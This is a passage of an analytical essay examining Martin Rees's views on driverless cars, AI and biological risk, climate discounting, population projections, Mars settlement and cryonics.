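Less than six years later, in June 2024, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to everyone in San Francisco. State data show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square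 miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's self-driving cars carried the public on city streets for years before the company offered motorway rides in late 2025, the reverse of the order Rees expected. Hacking has not been the main obstacle. The industry's worst setback came in 2023, when a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's permit.

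A defender of Rees could point to the word "traditional". Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public in Denver*, described the 14 cities as coming "ahead of its international expansion", so they did not include the old European centres that Rees, a Cambridge professor, may well have had in mind. Waymo's cars also carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they now drive in California, which is a poor sign for the business. But the Californian figures show that a great many people will get into a driverless car on an ordinary road, which Rees doubted.

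### Signing and doubting

Rees's public statements since then seem at first to show that he changed his mind and then changed it back. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The other signatories included Omohundro, Tallinn and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In an undated episode listed by CSER, an interviewer asked Rees why he counts AI among the foremost existential risks.

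Yet Rees told the broadcaster Andrew Keen, probably around 15 August 2025, that he was "very skeptical" about AI takeover, according to the show notes of Keen On America. The notes are undated, but they call the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton "yesterday's guest", and a podcast directory listed Hinton's episode, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, as 14 days old on 28 August 2025.

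He told Keen that he worried more about dependence on the worldwide networks that run electricity grids and the internet. If an attack or a malfunction brought them down, he said, society could collapse within "two or three days". A year later, when Feder (2026) asked for his worst nightmare in the Physics Today article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, he named an engineered pandemic or, again, a breakdown of those networks.

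Rees could sign the statement and keep his doubts without contradicting himself. The statement gives no probability, and he had already defended the study of improbable threats when he spoke to Conn. The word "alongside" also does not mean that the risks are equally large.

The statement also concerns extinction from AI, which is broader than takeover, so someone who thinks machines will never seize control could still sign it for fear that people will use them to cause a catastrophe. Rees's signature is weak evidence that he ever thought takeover likely. His view appears to have changed very little between 2018 and 2026.

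### When AI helps with biology

The ranking assumes that the dangers of AI and biotechnology can be separated. But Rees had listed "bio, cyber, and AI" together when he warned about small groups. If AI lowers the skill needed to misuse biology, some of the biological risk is also an AI risk.

Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives evidence on both sides. In spring 2025, the non-profit SecureBio gave people and models virology troubleshooting problems chosen to test the practical knowledge that scientists normally gain in the lab. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. By December 2025, OpenAI was describing a later model as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm.

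A trial in a real laboratory gave more reassuring results. The non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt five laboratory tasks, some with help from a language model and the others with only the internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful source.

That trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and the best models are now much more capable.

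Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices. In tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' work but confused beginners. This fits poorly with Rees's picture of bio-hacking as a student recreation, since the person who gains most from AI may be a trained virologist with a grudge. Skill is also not the only barrier to biological attacks, since they remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year.

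Two people could agree about every fact and still rank AI and biotechnology differently, depending on how they count the biological risk that AI adds. Suppose that without AI there would be one serious attempt per decade, with a 1% chance of success. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, the risk per decade rises from 1% to about 4%. One person could count all of this as biological risk, while another could attribute three-quarters of it to AI.

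Rees's view makes more sense as a claim that people who misuse technology are more dangerous than machines that take over. That claim is defensible, though the aggression argument does little to support it. It would not justify neglecting AI, because keeping models from helping attackers would help reduce the biological danger. But David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on such risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

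## What we owe to future people: climate, population, Mars and cryonics

Rees told Conn that climate change is not an existential risk, though people should worry about it. He thinks most people in the policy debate accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and that nobody knows exactly how much. In his view, they disagree mainly about ethics and economics, particularly how much people today should pay to protect those who will be alive in 2100.

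Economists usually approach this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits:

present value = damage / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the damage occurs. The table applies the formula to $1 trillion of damage, with *t* counted from 2018.

| Discount rate | Damage in 2050 counts as | Damage in 2100 counts as |
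|---|---|---|
| 5% | $210 billion | $18 billion |
| 2% | $531 billion | $197 billion |
| 1% | $727 billion | $442 billion |

Rees said that anyone who discounts at 5% a year gives no weight to what happens after about 2050. This is an overstatement, since damage in 2050 would still get 21% of the weight of the same damage in 2018. Damage in 2100 would get less than 2%.

But few specialists seem to want a rate that high. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting disentangled* (2018) and found that more than three-quarters would accept 2%. At that rate, damage in 2100 counts nearly eleven times as much as at 5%.

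### Later or richer

Rees's moral objection is that discounting means we "discriminate on grounds of date of birth". This is a good objection to only one part of the discount rate. The Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics, separates the parts:

*r* = δ + η*g*

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which discounts people's wellbeing merely because they live later. The second term accounts for changes in wealth. In it, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's income halves the benefit they get from an extra dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

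Caring equally about a baby and a middle-aged person means setting δ to zero, but the wealth term, η*g*, remains. *The Ramsey Rule*, a book chapter on discounting, explains that in a growing economy, investing for the future means poorer people sacrifice for wealthier ones. The wealth term discounts future people's dollars, not their welfare. The Conversation's *Bjorn Lomborg's consensus approach is blind to inequality* overlooks this when it treats any discount rate as valuing future people's welfare below our own.

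The wealth term can be large. Lomborg (2020), in *Welfare in the 21st century*, used UN climate panel scenarios in which average welfare rises to 450% of today's level by 2100. If incomes rise that much, an extra dollar in 2100 is worth 22% of a dollar today when η is 1, and 5% when η is 2. So a person who treats all generations equally but sets η at 2 might still count $1 trillion of damage in 2100 as $50 billion today.

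Rees could have replied better with a point he made to Conn, that climate change mainly threatens people in poor countries. Those people may not share in the average rise in income. If a farmer in 2100 earns half as much as an American taxpayer earns today, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the farmer (with η at 1), so a transfer from the taxpayer to the farmer calls for a negative discount rate.

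Lomborg can answer that even poorer people are alive now. If the farmer's grandparents earn a quarter of what the farmer will, a dollar does them four times as much good today. In *The Rich World's Climate Distraction* (2026), Lomborg and the economist Indermit Gill argue that rich countries and development institutions have put climate policy ahead of urgent, cost-effective help for the poor. Lomborg also expects welfare in 2100 to be 434% of today's level, compared with 450% without climate damage, a loss of only about 3.6%.

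Rees attributed Lomborg's priorities to a 5% discount rate, but much of Lomborg's case holds even when δ is zero. It is weaker on two other points. Governments that spend less on climate policy may not give the savings to the poor. And Lomborg's 3.6% is a central estimate, whereas Rees wanted to pay "an insurance premium" against the worst outcomes. If warming left people in 2100 poorer than we are, the wealth term would be a reason to count their losses more heavily than our own.

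Pure time preference (δ) matters most for people born long after today's babies. Grist's *Bjorn Lomborg and climate change mitigation* reports a model run with δ set to zero, where cutting emissions by 90% avoids $3.80 of damage for every dollar spent. Without the cuts, damage in the model reaches 8.6% of world output by 2100 and as much as 68% by 2300. Even a δ of 1% would give people living in 2300 only about 6% of the weight given to people living today.

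Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether δ should be zero, and Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, has surveyed the arguments on both sides. One reason for a small positive δ is that there may be nobody left to benefit. Nicholas Stern's 2006 climate review for the British government used 0.1% a year for this reason, which gives people in 2100 more than 90% of full weight. A more troubling argument is that if all future generations count fully, the present one may owe them nearly everything it can save.

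### The asteroid

In *On the Future*, Rees compared climate change with an asteroid that has a 10% chance of hitting Earth in 2100. He wrote that people would act on the asteroid threat rather than leave it to later generations with better technology. Conn thought they would put it off. Rees conceded, "We might not even in that case," but still thought a sudden impact would be easier to picture than slow warming and the remedy would be clearer.

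In early 2025 astronomers briefly estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Observatories tracked it closely until they ruled out that danger, but tracking an asteroid is cheap and 2032 was only seven years away.

The comparison is also a weaker argument against discounting than Rees supposed. If the asteroid impact would destroy $1,000 trillion of value, a 10% chance of impact means an expected loss of $100 trillion. Discounted at 5% a year from 2100 to 2018, that is still $1.8 trillion, far more than a space mission costs. So even someone who discounts the future heavily should want to deflect the asteroid. The example instead supports Rees's case for insurance against the worst climate outcomes.

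### How many people

Conn asked how Rees reconciled longer lives with a crowded planet. Rees pointed out that the population had doubled in 50 years, but food production had grown faster, so the mass starvation that some people predicted in the 1960s and 1970s hadn't happened. He blamed today's famines on war and on people being too poor to buy food.

Rees thinks Earth can support only so many people, but he would not name a maximum because it depends on how they live. He said Earth could not sustain even 2 billion people who used energy and ate beef like present-day Americans, but it might support 10 or even 20 billion who lived austerely. Ten times as many people can live on the same resources if each uses a tenth as much.

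Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, estimate that Earth can support 2.5 billion people sustainably and about 12 billion at most. They compared the population's size with its yearly growth rate, which rose with population until the middle of the twentieth century and has fallen as population has grown since 1962. The maximum is the population at which the growth rate would reach zero if the later trend continued. The rate fell from about 2.1% with 3.1 billion people to about 0.9% with 8.1 billion, or 0.24 percentage points for each extra billion, so it would reach zero after about 3.75 billion more. The sustainable figure is roughly the population in 1950, when the earlier trend ended.

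Neither calculation measures how much food, water or energy the planet can supply. Growth has slowed largely because people have smaller families, and the trend would look the same if their reasons had nothing to do with the environment. Phillip Haubrock made a similar objection. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to comment*, answered that environmental limits can act through social causes such as the cost of raising children. But they agreed that a "sustainable" capacity "cannot be value-free", because it depends on what standard of living people find acceptable. Rees gives a similar reason for not naming a number.

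He was less careful with his forecasts. The table compares them with the medium projections in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2017), which were current when he spoke, and with the 2024 revision, which INED's *Projections by continent* (2024) tabulates.

| Forecast | Rees, 2018 | UN, 2017 | UN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 2050 | About 9 billion | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion |
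| World population in 2100 | No figure | 11.2 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Africans for every European in 2100 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

Rees said only that there "might" be ten Africans for every European, but that figure was well above the UN's projection even in 2018. The projected change is still large, since there are only about two Africans for every European today.

Rees hoped the population would peak at 9 billion in 2050 and then fall. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. But Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity has probably already dropped below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), their model puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, close to what Rees hoped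 for. The population would keep growing until then because so many people are young and have yet to have children.

Sustained low fertility might shrink the population more than Rees would like. If women averaged 1.5 children when 2.1 were needed to replace each generation, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Ten generations would reduce 9 billion people to roughly 300 million. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that a population can become small enough to be highly vulnerable to threats that a larger one would survive.

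Rees also told Conn that large families have "negative externalities", meaning harmful effects on other people. They do, but children also grow up to pay taxes, care for the old and invent things. Rees left out the children themselves, most of whom will be glad to have been born. He did not discuss whether that counts in favour of having them, which is one of the hardest questions in population ethics.

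### Mars as an escape and as insurance

Conn wondered whether people could move to Mars to relieve overpopulation. Rees called mass emigration "a dangerous delusion", a view he attributed to Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that nowhere else in the solar system is as comfortable as the top of Everest or the South Pole, and that dealing with climate change is "a dawdle" compared with making Mars habitable.

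Population growth figures support him. The world was gaining about 83 million people a year in 2017, so 227,000 people would have had to leave Earth every day just to hold the population steady. Musk has talked of ships that carry 100 passengers, and moving that many people would take more than 2,200 full ones a day.

But Musk mainly argues for settling Mars as insurance against extinction. In a 2017 article he said that humanity will eventually face an extinction event if it stays on Earth, and he proposed a self-sustaining city of about a million people on Mars. His argument doesn't depend on Mars being comfortable, since the city would be a refuge.

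A Mars settlement could be valuable insurance against human extinction. If the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and the settlement would survive half the disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, it would cut the risk by half a percentage point, which is fifty times the reduction Rees thought would justify centres like CSER.

But this insurance would work only if the settlers could live without supplies from Earth. A town that imported its medicines and computer chips would also die out after a catastrophe on Earth, only more slowly. Rees told Carnegie Council that he hoped a few individuals might be living on Mars by 2100, far short of a million. If he is right about the pace, the insurance would come too late for the century that worries him most. Shelters on Earth might also give much of the same protection for far less money, because Earth would still have breathable air even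 after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike.

### Adventurers and their descendants

Rees is nevertheless keen for a few people to go to Mars, at their own risk and with private money. If he were American, he would not support NASA's human spaceflight programme, because robots can do more and more of the work. He told Carnegie Council that the space shuttle failed twice in 135 launches, a rate that many test pilots and adventurers would accept, but that each failure was a national trauma. Private companies can take bigger risks and so keep their costs down.

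Private funding for spaceflight also has limits. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa was planning a trip around the Moon, which came up in the interview, but he cancelled it in 2024 after long delays to SpaceX's rocket.

Rees's deeper reason for cheering the pioneers on is what their descendants might become. People are badly adapted to Mars, so settlers there would have a strong motive to alter themselves with genetics and machinery, and no regulators nearby to stop them. Within two or three centuries they might be post-human, a different kind of being from us. Some might become near-immortal electronic machines, able to make voyages lasting millions of years, so intelligence that began on Earth could spread through the galaxy.

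Rees contrasts this with Darwinian evolution, which takes about a million years to produce a new species. He thinks it is nonsense to imagine humans watching the Sun die in five billion years, because whatever is alive then will not be human.

Rees's forecast that the first post-humans will appear in space is hard to reconcile with his views on biotechnology. He wants to restrain human redesign on Earth and leave it to the "crazy pioneers" in space, yet he also thinks that rules about biotechnology are unenforceable and that someone, somewhere, will do whatever can be done. If so, the first post-humans could just as well appear on Earth, where the laboratories are. He could answer that redesigning people takes clinics and many years, so governments can monitor it more easily than a single release of a virus, but that would mean his claim that someone will do "whatever can be done" is too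 broad.

There is also a moral problem, because adventurers can consent to a dangerous flight for themselves but not for a child. The first genetically altered children on Mars would suffer for their parents' mistakes, far from any good hospital. Someone who objects to discrimination by date of birth should care about them too.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Rees told Undark that whether he would welcome electronic successors depends on whether they would be conscious. Even a very capable machine might be what philosophers call a zombie, something that behaves intelligently but has no experiences. When he wrote about this in a newspaper, some readers were delighted by the thought of deeper intellects, while others found it sad that nothing might be left to appreciate the beauty of nature.

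If good and bad exist only in experience, a galaxy full of zombies, machines that experience nothing, has no more value than an empty one. People who replaced themselves with such machines would be causing their own extinction without realizing it.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this need not happen. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their own experiences. Their consciousness could vanish suddenly with one replacement, fade while they go on sincerely describing vivid colours, or stay. Chalmers found the last possibility the most plausible. A sceptic could reply that people might be badly wrong about their own experience, or that a chip couldn't do everything a neuron does.

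By the same argument, no behavioural test could settle the matter, because the person would behave identically in all three cases. Consciousness alone would not make the electronic future good, since machines that could enjoy a sunset could presumably also suffer, and a galaxy of suffering machines would be worse than a galaxy of zombies.

### "Refugees from the past"

Conn's last big topic was cryonics, the storage of dead people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. The term used in the episode is cryogenics, which is the general science of cold. Rees knows people who wear medallions with instructions to freeze them immediately if they die suddenly. He said that Alcor, a company in Arizona, replaces their blood with liquid nitrogen. Such companies actually replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze to limit ice damage, and use liquid nitrogen to keep the body cold.

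Rees thinks cryonics has almost no chance of working and would be selfish even if it did. The revived would be "refugees from the past" in an unfamiliar world, and people would feel obliged to look after them. He said we accept such a duty to someone driven out of the Amazonian forest, but cryonics customers choose to impose themselves on others.

Parents also choose to create people whom others must help to teach, treat and house, and few of us call them selfish for it. The comparison is imperfect because parents do most of the work themselves, while a cryonics customer leaves it all to strangers. But customers can leave money to help with this: $10,000 earning 2% a year above inflation would grow to about $525,000 in 200 years. That would pay for a revived person's housing and retraining, but it wouldn't provide friends.

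People frozen by cryonics would wake up only if people in the future decided to revive them. Rees could fairly say that this is not a free choice. Once revival was safe and cheap, leaving someone frozen might seem like abandoning a patient in a coma. His own principle that a person born in 1942 should matter as much as one born in 2200 also supports a duty to revive them. He objects to cryonics because the people who choose it would impose that duty on future generations.

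The burden cryonics would place on future people depends on how many sign up. Companies have frozen only several hundred people so far, too few to be much of a burden in a world of billions. If everyone were frozen, at around 60 million deaths a year, each century would leave some 6 billion people waiting for revival. Reviving them would be a serious imposition and would undermine Rees's hope for a smaller population.

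Rees also wanted to see the technology work on an animal first. It had already worked on very simple animals. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that tiny worms still remembered a smell they had learned before being cooled in liquid nitrogen and revived. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys at very low temperature for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, which survived on them. A German team reported in 2025 that slices of mouse brain had regained electrical activity after similar treatment. But nobody is known to have revived a whole mammal from the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

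Rees's doubts about the science weaken his moral complaint. If a thousand frozen people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revival, future generations could expect to look after one of them.
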